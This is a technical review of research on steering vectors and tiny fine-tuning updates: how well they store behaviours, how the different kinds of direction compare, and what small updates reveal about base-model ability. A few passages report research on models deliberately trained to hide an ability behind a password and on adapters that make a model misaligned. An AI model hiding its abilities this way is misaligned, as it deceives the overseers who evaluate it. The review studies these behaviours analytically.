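Fitted constant vectors fall short most clearly on DreamBooth, a method that teaches an image generator a new subject from a few pictures and ties it to a trigger word. Meral and colleagues invented six people to ensure that the subjects were new. One image model drew a portrait of each person from a written description, and another redrew the person in nine more scenes. The researchers trained a DreamBooth LoRA on each set of ten pictures, then fitted both constant vectors and a smaller LoRA to the DreamBooth LoRA's behaviour. The smaller LoRA had as many parameters as the vectors.

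They measured identity with a face-recognition model, on 25 new prompts with four starting noises each. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the DreamBooth LoRA's gain, and the same-size LoRA recovered 81% to 91%. The same-size LoRA was ahead for all six people, by 8 to 14 points. For four public DreamBooth models of other subjects, the vectors recovered 73% to 95% of the gain in similarity, and the same-size LoRA recovered 94% to 100%.

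These percentages overstate how well the vectors worked, since a face can score fairly high without being the right face. Images made with the vectors matched a person's general look but showed someone else. They also lacked the painted face of a toy cat and the thorns of a cactus character.

After RL, by contrast, a same-size LoRA had no clear advantage on these image models, which fits the argument that demonstrations contain more to store than rewards do. A new face may also require features that no constant vector can make the frozen network produce. But the same-size LoRA also missed 9% to 19% of the gain, so some of the shortfall probably comes from having few parameters. The LoRA had both two directions per matrix and variable gains, and the experiment doesn't show which of these helped. The researchers also didn't train vectors directly on the pictures, which might have found better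 constants.

The vectors did handle the trigger word well. Without it, their images resembled the public subjects no more than the DreamBooth LoRAs' images did. So the difficulty was storing the subject's details, not making a constant vector respond to a word.

### Traits that resist steering

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) computed contrastive vectors for 53 traits, from empathy to sarcasm, in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A language model scored how strongly each answer expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. They call a trait natural if the unsteered model scores at least 70 and steering adds at most 10 points. A trait that starts below 70 is steerable if steering adds at least 10 points and intractable if it adds less.

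Qwen had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural and 1 intractable. gpt-oss had 18 steerable, 29 natural and 5 intractable, and it refused to write the examples needed to compute a vector for one more trait, "evil". Most of the traits that barely moved were natural, meaning they were already present. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being goal-oriented, were natural in both models.

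Even the intractable label is weak evidence about what a constant vector can do. The gain is averaged over all the layers tested, at the highest strength, so a trait that responds well at one layer can still fail the test. The vector for "evil" is missing because data collection failed.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found larger differences between kinds of behaviour. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 with contrastive vectors for 50 behaviours and compared the results with telling the model which role to play.

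| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The scores measure only how strongly the trait appears. Steering also reduced average coherence from about 88 to 49.3, and the steered model's answers often strayed from the question.

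Bas and Novak's low score for public figures is evidence against their method more than against constant vectors in general. They conclude that steering can amplify dispositions but struggles to supply knowledge. However, a prompt that names Curie doesn't supply her biography either, and the model recalls it. A constant vector can do something similar. Wang and colleagues' trained vector for Tokyo let Gemma answer factual questions about the city when the prompt referred to it only by a codename. They added the vector only at the codename's tokens, while Bas and Novak used one averaged vector at one layer.

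For writing style, the pattern looks more like a limit of what a single direction can express. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested vectors for 36 styles on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each style, they chose the layer and strength that expressed it most strongly while keeping the text coherent. Bullet points, a formal tone and rhetorical questions worked well in both models. Rhymes, screenplays and third-person narration were among the least effective.

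Adding a constant vector suits a formal tone, which affects nearly every word. A rhyme, however, matters at the end of a line, and the right word depends on an earlier line. The frozen model could still time the rhymes if the vector made it start a poem. Some failures clearly depend on the model, since emojis worked well only in Qwen and onomatopoeia only in Llama.

The vectors' effects also depended on the task. Subbiah and colleagues computed and tuned the vectors on short general questions, then used them for summaries and emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries, but the tweet style became stronger in both models.

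*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, an Alignment Forum article, describes many behaviours as unsteerable even after a search over all layers and strengths. It suggests that models may represent some concepts nonlinearly and recommends more general methods. The search covered only contrastive vectors, so gradient descent might still have found a constant vector that worked.

### Inputs on which steering backfires

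A vector can also work on average but fail on many inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that in many datasets, steering moved almost half of the inputs away from the intended behaviour. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at normal strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. Extreme strengths steered nearly all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off topic. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) also notes that a single strength can be too much for some inputs and too little for others.

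*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired examples used to compute the vectors pointed in similar directions. If the differences have equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of 0.3 with the steering vector, for example, that vector accounts for only 9% of their total squared length.

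Steering was also more reliable when positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. Bas and Novak found no relationship between separation and success (correlation −0.05), but they measured the raw gap between the two groups' averages, and groups with a large gap can still overlap if each is widely spread.

Braun concludes that a constant vector is too simple to approximate many behaviours. His results are consistent with that, but they would also be consistent with a behaviour that has one good direction and noisy examples. Seven ways of wording the prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed similarly, so the vector found by averaging isn't the only useful one.

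More direct evidence comes from repairing a steering vector while keeping it a constant at the same layer. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply the loss curves as the vector moves in different directions, then removed the vector's components along the 15 most sharply curved ones. Those components usually made up 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length.

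For positive sentiment in Mistral-7B at layer 13, this raised the score of the generated text from 0.67 to 0.97. For sycophancy, where the aim was to make models correct misconceptions, both the original and repaired vectors reduced honesty, but the repaired ones reduced it less. Part of the benefit may come from disturbing the model less. In Llama, the removal cut the change in next-token probabilities to between a quarter and a third of its original size, and a lower steering strength might have done the same.

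Another of their tests is harder to explain that way. They made a "flat" vector by keeping only the part of the original along the flattest directions and scaling it up to the original length. With the original sycophancy vector in Mistral at layer 19, the right opening word was 0.028 less probable than the wrong one. With the flat vector, it was 0.317 more probable. On sentiment in Qwen at layer 21, the flat vector favoured the right word in all 1,000 tests. At least in these cases, the contrastive method had picked a poor constant shift, and the inputs did not need opposite ones.

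### Several traits at once

Adding two steering vectors often weakens at least one of the traits. Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, with both vectors at layer 20 and full strength. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, and one trait dominated in 67. In the other 40, both traits lost more than 20 points compared with steering for each trait alone.

All 40 of these failures involved two steerable traits. A natural trait is harder to lose because the model expresses it without help. Adding both vectors at full strength also makes the total push larger than either alone, so some of the failures may come from too much steering. Some pairs of traits, such as optimistic and somber, are hard to combine in one answer by any method.

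Subbiah and colleagues compared five ways of combining two style vectors. Average expression of the styles fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100. Scaling the vectors to equal length and averaging them kept the text coherent, but the other methods mostly didn't. With four styles, most methods produced text that showed little or no sign of the requested styles.

Part of that decline comes from the averaging itself. When four vectors of equal length are averaged at a fixed overall strength, each contributes half as much as it would in a pair. If they are at right angles, the total push is also about 30% weaker than a pair's. This would explain why coherence rose as Subbiah and colleagues added styles, and they suggest that the strength needs to rise with the number of vectors.

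The sum of two constant vectors is also a constant vector. These experiments therefore test whether the sum of two separately computed vectors works well for both traits, and often it doesn't. Training one vector on both traits together would better test whether any constant vector works well for both.

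## How learned directions compare with contrastive and probe directions

A probe, a contrastive vector and a trained steering vector each give one direction per layer, but they are calculated differently and can point in very different directions, even in a simple model.

### What each direction optimises

Take activations h from examples with and without some property, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the means of the two sets. The contrastive vector is μ₊ − μ₋, which simply joins the means. Training a probe minimises classification error, so θ·h separates the sets as well as a linear score can. If both sets are bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best probe direction is

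θ ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

A steering vector s is trained to raise the reward, or the probability of the wanted text, so it depends on what later layers do with the activation. It needn't separate the sets at all.

Suppose h has two features. Within each set, both have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The means of the sets differ by (2, 1.6), so the contrastive vector points in that direction. The trained vector points along (0, 1) because later layers use only the second feature.

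The probe points along (1, 0). The difference of 1.6 in the second feature is exactly what its correlation with the first predicts (0.8 × 2), so the second feature adds nothing to a classifier that already uses the first.

| Direction, scaled to length 1 | Detection (AUROC) | Change in the second feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0 |
| Contrastive (0.78, 0.62) | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Trained (0, 1) | 0.87 | 1 |

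AUROC is the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. The learned, contrastive and probe directions all detect the property well, but steering with the probe direction does nothing.

Training can also leave a vector partly undetermined. The first feature doesn't affect the output, so the gradient along it is zero. A vector that starts at (3, 0) might end at (3, 2), and one that starts at zero would end at (0, 2). The two vectors have the same effect but a cosine similarity of 0.55.

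### Detection and steering on AxBench

The same gap between detection and steering appears in real models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these kinds of direction on 500 concepts, at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. Each concept had 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that contained the concept, and the Gemma model wrote the other half. The difference between the means may therefore partly reflect the two models' different writing styles.

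To test steering, the researchers added each vector to the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the rest.

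| Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains a single vector w both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. During training, the added vector's strength is the average of the k largest detection scores w·h in the text, with negative scores set to zero. A penalty pushes the remaining scores towards zero. For comparison, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

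The trained steering vector's score of 0.026 is puzzling, because the vector was trained to change the model's output. The choice of steering strength may explain the score. The other vectors had length 1, while this one kept its length from training, which used a fixed strength. In the steering test, the researchers multiplied each vector by a steering factor and by the largest detection score for the concept. A longer vector also has larger detection scores, so the added shift would grow with the square of its length.

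Later results on the same benchmark indicate that the very low score in *AxBench* came from the training recipe rather than from trained vectors in general. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu and colleagues trained vectors of the same form to predict the same kind of text, but varied the strength at random during training and tuned the settings more carefully. These vectors averaged 0.650 over the same four combinations of model and layer.

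The training objective also matters. Wu and colleagues' own method, RePS, trains on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training favours the answer with the concept when the vector is active, and the other answer when the vector's direction is projected out. RePS vectors averaged 0.720, while BiPO, an older method that also trains on pairs, averaged 0.192. Wu and colleagues suspect that BiPO keeps the steered model too close to the original, which is very unlikely to mention an unrelated concept.

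A rank-4 LoRA trained with RePS averaged 0.714 on the Gemma 2 models, about the same as the single vector. On Gemma 3 27B, the vector scored 1.269 and the LoRA 0.982, though a wider search over settings might have helped the LoRA. Prompting still scored highest on that model, at 1.547.

Choosing a direction by how well it detects a concept doesn't reliably improve steering. In *AxBench*, sparse autoencoder features scored 0.165 for steering when the researchers chose them by their existing text labels. When they instead chose the features that best classified the training examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell slightly, to 0.157. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026, *Steering LLMs?*) came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark by selecting and labelling features with a different supervised method. The low steering scores in *AxBench* are therefore due at least partly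 to which features the researchers chose.

Steering vectors can be learned from a single example, according to work cited by Wang and colleagues. One example constrains the vector even less than a larger dataset does, so success on that example doesn't show how the vector will behave on other prompts.

### When averaging finds the wrong part

In Meral and colleagues' image models, averaged vectors performed worse than fitted ones, for reasons that differed by reward. The researchers computed each average by running the base and tuned models on the same noisy states and taking the mean difference at the block's output. They worked one block at a time, with the earlier vectors already in place, to avoid counting any change twice.

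On PickScore, the human-preference reward, most of the gap arose because the averages were too short. When Meral and colleagues scaled them up to the lengths of the fitted vectors, recovery rose from 61% to about 79%, so the averages already had nearly the right direction.

The gap on text rendering was much wider (21.5% against 94.4%), and it came from the direction. When Meral and colleagues removed the part of the fitted vectors that lay along the averages, the remaining perpendicular part kept 96% of the fitted vectors' gain.

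One might expect the fitted and averaged vectors to look very different, but they probably don't. Fitting started from the averages, and after a shorter run the fitted vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with them. At that similarity, the part at right angles makes up only

1 − 0.97² ≈ 6%

of the squared length. If this also holds for the final vectors, about 6% of their squared length accounts for nearly all of their effect on text rendering.

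A second short run, which started from zero, raised the reward by 0.317, compared with 0.324 for the run that started from the averages. The two sets of vectors had a similarity of only 0.33, but the change that training made to the averages had a similarity of 0.90 to the vectors from the second run. Training produced nearly the same useful change in both runs, and the first run's vectors also kept the averages they started from, as with the toy vectors (3, 2) and (0, 2).

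Some of the nearly useless part lies along the directions in which the base model's activations vary most. In the text stream, the eight strongest of these directions accounted for 64% of the squared length of the text-rendering vectors. Removing the vectors' components along these eight directions at every block left 106% of the gain, while keeping only those components left 8%. Averaging captures large changes in activations whether or not they affect the output, which may be why it did so badly on this reward.

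### Dissimilar vectors from repeated training

For the hidden cities and functions, an obvious candidate for the right steering vector is the difference between the activations for the real name and the codename. If "City 12345" stands for London, this is the average activation for "London" over many sentences minus the activation for "City 12345". Wang and colleagues found that steering with this difference works well at early layers, although the vectors they trained barely resembled it. For functions, a trained vector was no more similar to the difference vector for its own function than to those for other functions.

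Wang and colleagues also trained a vector for one function five times with different random seeds, and the resulting vectors had low similarity to one another.

The runs may still share a useful direction. Suppose every trained vector has a similarity c with that direction and is otherwise random. Two runs then have an average similarity of c², which is only 0.25 if c is 0.5. Averaging five such vectors of equal length would partly cancel the random parts and raise the similarity with the useful direction from 0.5 to about 0.79. If the average steered better than the separate vectors when scaled to the same length, that would support this explanation.

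Gemma 3's design may add to the differences. The vectors enter before a normalisation that multiplies each entry by its own learned weight. Entries with small weights can differ between runs because they barely affect the residual stream.

Even the similarity of 0.17 between the vectors that Vakada and colleagues trained with and without correct answers is well above chance. The similarity between two random vectors with 100,352 entries would almost always fall between −0.01 and 0.01.

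### How many directions work?

A 2024 forum report, which Sinii and colleagues cite, gives much stronger evidence of redundancy. It describes more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that make a small Qwen chat model write code. The search started from a code-writing vector at layer 8, then used gradient descent to find new vectors that produced the same activations at layer 16, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

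The new vectors needed a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original, and those tested at length 7 didn't produce code. This suggests that they might all contain a little of one useful direction. For orthogonal vectors, the squared similarities with any one direction add up to at most 1, so 800 of them can't all have a similarity above

1/√800 ≈ 0.035

A vector of length 20 with a similarity of 0.035 to the useful direction gives a push of 0.7 along that direction. The original vector, at length 7, would give the same push with a similarity of only 0.1.

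However, the average of the first 20 vectors didn't produce code, and averages worked only after being scaled back up. This explanation doesn't account for that, because an average keeps any component that all the vectors share and so should have worked without scaling. The later layers' nonlinear response must therefore matter, perhaps because the model switches to code only when the steering is strong enough.

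Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the general claim that a model's outputs cannot determine a unique steering vector. For a small strength α, the output scores o change approximately linearly:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to h. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. Any multiple of v₀ works too, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

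The argument holds for a single prompt if such a v₀ exists, but it doesn't show that any single v₀ works for all prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath define equivalent vectors as ones that give the same output on *every* prompt, and J changes from prompt to prompt. Just before the final normalisation, for example, rescaling h leaves the output almost unchanged, so h itself is practically a solution. But h is different for each prompt, and adding one prompt's h to another prompt's activations changes the output.

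Their experiments used contrastive vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to the contrastive vector and compared the trait scores with and without it. The average difference was below 0.2 standard deviations for every trait, which they consider negligible. In a larger test with 50 random directions per trait, the average difference exceeded 0.2 standard deviations in three of the ten combinations of trait and model.

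Because the original vector was still present in all of these tests, they show only that a small random addition has little effect, not that a different direction can do the same job.

Another experiment replaced the contrastive vector with the direction along which activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their trait scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. In the most extreme case, sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions but gave similar scores. This is hard to accept as evidence that they are equivalent, because the measure compares the steered models with each other, and two vectors with little effect would also give similar scores.

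Direction does seem to matter for Sinii and colleagues' mathematics vectors, since the replacements they trained at right angles to the originals, at layers 14 and 15 of Qwen, did worse. If only one direction is useful and the original vector has similarity c with it, an orthogonal vector can reach a similarity of

√(1 − c²)

With c = 0.5 this is 0.87, so the orthogonal vector should have done better than the original. Its failure suggests that c was above about 0.71, assuming that a single direction produces the effect and that training finds the best vector allowed.

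Retraining one vector at each of two layers doesn't rule out other good solutions elsewhere. Solving mathematics problems may also be a stricter test than producing something that looks like code. Many different vectors can evidently produce the same behaviour, but they can differ greatly in how well they work and how large they must be.

### Comparing effects instead of angles

Cosine similarity at the layer where vectors enter can mislead about whether they have similar effects. On text rendering, vectors with a similarity of 0.97 differed greatly in effect, while others with a similarity of 0.33 worked about equally well. High similarity between vectors from separate runs is good evidence that training found the same thing twice, but low similarity shows little without a comparison of their effects.

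The shift that each vector causes in later layers is more informative, because components that the model ignores tend to fade. The rank-one misalignment adapter and the contrastive vector at its layer looked almost unrelated, for instance, but their effects grew more alike in later layers. For small vectors, one can also build this into the comparison with the matrix F from the section on subliminal learning, which measures how strongly each direction affects the model's text:

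similarity(u, v) = u·Fv / √((u·Fu)(v·Fv))

In the toy model, only the second feature has an effect, so (3, 2) and (0, 2) have a similarity of 1. The probe direction has no effect, so its similarity to any direction is undefined.

Models can produce similar final outputs through different internal computations. Meral and colleagues used a stronger test than comparing outputs: they swapped attention between image models to check whether one model could use the other's intermediate results.

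Steering can't show whether a model depends on a direction, but ablation, which removes the direction, can test this. Meral and colleagues don't claim that the RL-tuned models need the fitted vectors to reach their gains. Projecting those vectors' directions out of the tuned models, with random directions as a control, would test whether the models need them.

However, successfully removing a direction doesn't show that later layers use it. In the toy model, the two sets differ on average by 1.6 in the second feature. Removing the probe direction leaves that difference unchanged, but removing the contrastive direction eliminates it, because the means differ only along that direction. The contrastive vector therefore passes the ablation test, although its similarity to the direction that later layers use is only 0.62. Testing whether two directions are interchangeable requires adding each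 at matched strengths on new prompts and comparing the outputs.

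## What an interpreter can infer from a small update

If one vector or 13 trained numbers can make a model much better at mathematics, it is tempting to conclude that the model could do the mathematics all along. The argument has three steps:

1. The update contains very little information.
2. The behaviour is complex, so most of what it requires must already be in the base model.
3. Training therefore elicited an existing ability and did not create a new one.

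The conclusion is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns almost everything in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to answer in. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) restates this hypothesis as a question about bits.

### How many bits an update contains

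At 16 bits per number, TinyLoRA's 13 coefficients take up 208 bits, a steering vector of width 4,096 takes up 65,536, and the rank-one adapter that made a Qwen model misaligned takes up about 303,000. These counts leave out anything else needed to rebuild each update.

TinyLoRA also needs its frozen random matrices, but these add few bits because a short random seed regenerates all of them. A seed chosen without regard to its results contains no information about mathematics. Picking the best of 1,000 seeds would add about 10 bits, and picking one layer out of 48 adds fewer than 6. Tuning the learning rate adds nothing, because its effect is already in the trained numbers.

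The singular vectors come from the base model, so they require no extra bits except for their signs, which Kulkarni and colleagues found differ between GPUs. With two directions per matrix, one extra bit per matrix is enough to specify the update. The 196 matrices therefore need 196 bits, almost as many as the coefficients, unless the code sets the signs by a rule. The code needs more bits than all of this, since a 500-character script takes up 4,000 bits.

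Vergara-Browne and colleagues include such costs by measuring whole programs. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it can use θ

Nobody can compute this minimum, so any working program gives only an upper limit. The researchers count the script and any data or weights stored in it, but not standard software libraries. Using a different programming language would change the length by up to a constant, which hardly matters for a program of several megabytes but could easily exceed 26 bytes. A few kilobytes is therefore a meaningful estimate of the information in an update, but a figure of 26 bytes mostly reflects what the count leaves out.

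On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The shortest programs were mostly compressed prompts, which change no weights. So the argument is right in its first step, that a few hundred bytes can make a very large difference to a score.

### Small updates to untrained networks

A small update can also be enough because the task is simple. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, showed this with networks that had learned nothing beforehand. They wrote a network's D weights as

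θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a frozen random matrix, and z contains the only d numbers that training can change. They raised d until the network reached 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training, and called that value the intrinsic dimension. They chose 90% because the dimension needed to match ordinary training fully varied widely.

In one toy example, 1,000 weights form ten groups of 100, and each group must add up to a given total. These ten constraints make the intrinsic dimension 10 and leave the other 990 dimensions free.

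A network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 trained numbers to classify handwritten digits. This count, called the intrinsic dimension, varied only by a factor of 1.33 across 20 networks of the same type, even though their number of weights varied by a factor of 24. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks that solve a physics equation reached the same final loss with ten trained numbers as with full training, although training took longer.

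Ten numbers are fewer than TinyLoRA's 13, but these networks started from random weights and had no existing ability to elicit. So the second step of the argument needs separate evidence that the task is hard without the base model.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to pretrained language models. With 200 trained numbers, RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, reached 90% of its fully tuned performance on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always answers "yes" would be right on the roughly two thirds of MRPC's pairs that do mean the same thing. The more informative finding is that the intrinsic dimension fell as pretraining went on and, after the same number of pretraining steps, tended to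 be lower for larger models.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that the measured intrinsic dimension depends on the optimiser and on how much extra loss one tolerates, so it isn't a fixed property of the task. Pruning a network to its largest weights and training those further often reaches a low loss with fewer parameters than a random subspace needs. But storing the pruned network also requires recording which weights remain, at up to 18 bits each for a network with 200,000 weights, so fewer parameters needn't mean fewer bits.

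Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition makes the missing evidence explicit. The information that a model contains about a task is

C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

where the first term is the length of the shortest program that works without the model. A short update makes only the second term small. For the digits, the first term is small too, at roughly 24,000 bits for 750 numbers plus some code. For mathematics it is probably enormous. Starting from random weights, no program the researchers tried got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K, while the pretrained weights allowed 67.6%. This doesn't prove that no short program exists, but it makes the second step reasonable for mathematics.

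The information that a small update relies on may come from instruction tuning rather than pretraining. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After instruction tuning, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score, partly because the tuning data included GSM8K's training problems. Many of TinyLoRA's results come from instruction-tuned models, so the ability may have come from instruction tuning there too.

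### Elicited or created?

Even if most of the necessary information is in the base model, training may still have created the ability. The base model could have all the parts without being able to combine them.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to tell eliciting from teaching in supervised training. They measure how much a model learns from n examples:

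EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. If the losses on 100 examples average 0.8 bits and the final test loss is 0.5 bits, the model has learned 30 bits. With random labels the result is about zero, because memorising them doesn't help the model with new examples.

On this account, eliciting an ability takes far fewer bits than teaching one. The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed what the model knew beforehand. Teaching it multiplication in one notation beforehand reduced the information it later needed for a related task by a factor of 10 to 100. So prior ability does make updates small, but a small update doesn't imply prior ability, as the digit and physics networks show.

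According to *Bits That Count*, a few bits in a single example can be enough to unlock much of a model's performance. Donoway and colleagues explain this by saying that one label can resolve many bits of uncertainty about which rule applies, even if the label itself has little entropy. This can't be true on average, because a yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit on average, but a rare label can supply more. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", a "yes" supplies 10 bits, but this happens only once in 1,024 cases. A worked solution with hundreds of tokens can supply more than one bit on average.

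*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% of the gain took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. If the smallest updates mainly correct the answer format, as some did in the mathematics experiments, an interpreter may learn little from them about how the model achieves the rest of the gain.

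A model can also have an ability that no single vector can bring out, so if steering fails to produce a behaviour, that doesn't show that the model lacks it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning was the best way to recover the ability without the password, while activation steering was ineffective.

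### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to give answers it already samples. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up with the RL model when k, the number of attempts per problem, is large. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from the AIME competition. They also tested a hybrid that used the RL model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, and otherwise sampled from the base model.

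| Attempts | Base model | RL model | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The RL model's lead disappears at 256 attempts. On Qwen3-8B, the base model scored slightly higher, at 68.3% against 66.8%. This supports the view that RL mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, but lucky guesses can raise AIME scores when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@256 of about 23%. The base model also gave more varied answers than the RL model, which gives it more chances to be right by luck.

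Evidence for new abilities can be just as misleading. On 19 problems, the base model failed all 16 attempts while the hybrid succeeded at least once. But a model that solves a problem 17% of the time has a 5% chance of failing 16 times in a row. The base model's score doubled between 16 and 256 attempts, so it could solve many of the problems that had looked impossible for it. At 256 attempts, the hybrid's lead over the base model could be due to chance.

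Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the base model improves when it favours the answers it was already likely to give. They raised the probability of each answer to the fourth power, using an approximate sampling method. This recovered 18% to 27% of the RL gain on MATH-500 and gave no consistent improvement on AIME. The shortfall is weak evidence that RL adds something new, because the sampler often produced no final answer on AIME and because likely answers are not always correct. If a wrong answer is twice as likely as the right one, the fourth power makes it 16 times as likely, whereas RL would favour the right one.

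The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the RL gain in the main experiment, although only about 4% of its tokens (still about 250 per solution) came from the RL model. Starting the base model's answer with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. The opening word "To" had a similar effect in Sinii and colleagues' experiments. The rest of the gain depended on choosing the right token in context. Forcing "Wait" at places chosen by a fixed rule cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Adding a constant to the logit of "Re", which acts like a last-layer steering vector for one token, didn't help either.

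*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes the other side of the dispute, arguing that RL creates abilities by improving small steps the model can already do and joining them into longer solutions. Suppose a problem takes six steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the model solves the problem about 26% of the time.

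This could also explain why longer training matters. RL gets no useful signal from a problem until an attempt succeeds, and improvement on easier problems can eventually lead to that first success. Zhang and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), which argues that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. Their experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters, and their main model came from training step 460, so the results provide little evidence about much longer runs.

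Whether the six-step solution counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. For practical purposes it is new, because nobody could have got it from the base model by sampling. But one steering vector might be enough to make all six steps more reliable, so a small update is compatible with either side of the dispute.

### Three claims that need different evidence

A successful small update often leads to claims about ordinary fine-tuning as well, which the update alone can't support.

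| Claim | Evidence it needs | Cases that supply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small update is enough | Train it alone and test it on new inputs against a sound baseline | Vectors for mathematics and images, adapters for misalignment |
| Ordinary fine-tuning makes an equivalent change | Take a small change from an unrestricted fine-tune, reproduce the effect with it, and remove the effect by removing it | Partly, the vectors fitted to RL-tuned image models and the misalignment direction |
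| Both use the same internal mechanism | Exchange intermediate results between the two models | The key-value swap in one image model |

A small update can be enough for a task even when ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find an equivalent one. Wang and colleagues' single-layer adapters learned the identity of a hidden city through what looked like one direction, but the usual adapters on every layer barely learned to generalise.

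In Li and colleagues' toy problem, ten constraints leave 990 free dimensions, so two training runs can both succeed with almost unrelated updates. Many different directions can also produce the same behaviour in a language model, so an update trained under a tight restriction needn't resemble the one that training would produce without it.

For misalignment, the evidence about ordinary fine-tuning is fairly good within a family of datasets, because a direction from one fine-tune removed most of the misalignment from another. But this doesn't show that both fine-tunes made the same change to the model.

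None of the language-model cases here has a test as direct as the swap between image models. One could run a similar test on Sinii and colleagues' models by replacing the RL-tuned model's attention outputs with those of the steered model and checking whether the RL-tuned model stays accurate.

### Why a short update can need a long explanation

C(T, δ | θ) measures how much one must add to the model, taking the model itself as given. An interpreter can't take the weights as given the way a computer can, because nobody understands what most of them do. For example, a random ten-letter password contains 47 bits, but explaining what it does to one of the locked models requires explaining both the lock and the hidden ability.

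The same is true of a steering vector. The vector is short and the same for every prompt, but its effect changes with the prompt and depends on every later layer, so explaining the effect mostly means explaining what those layers do.

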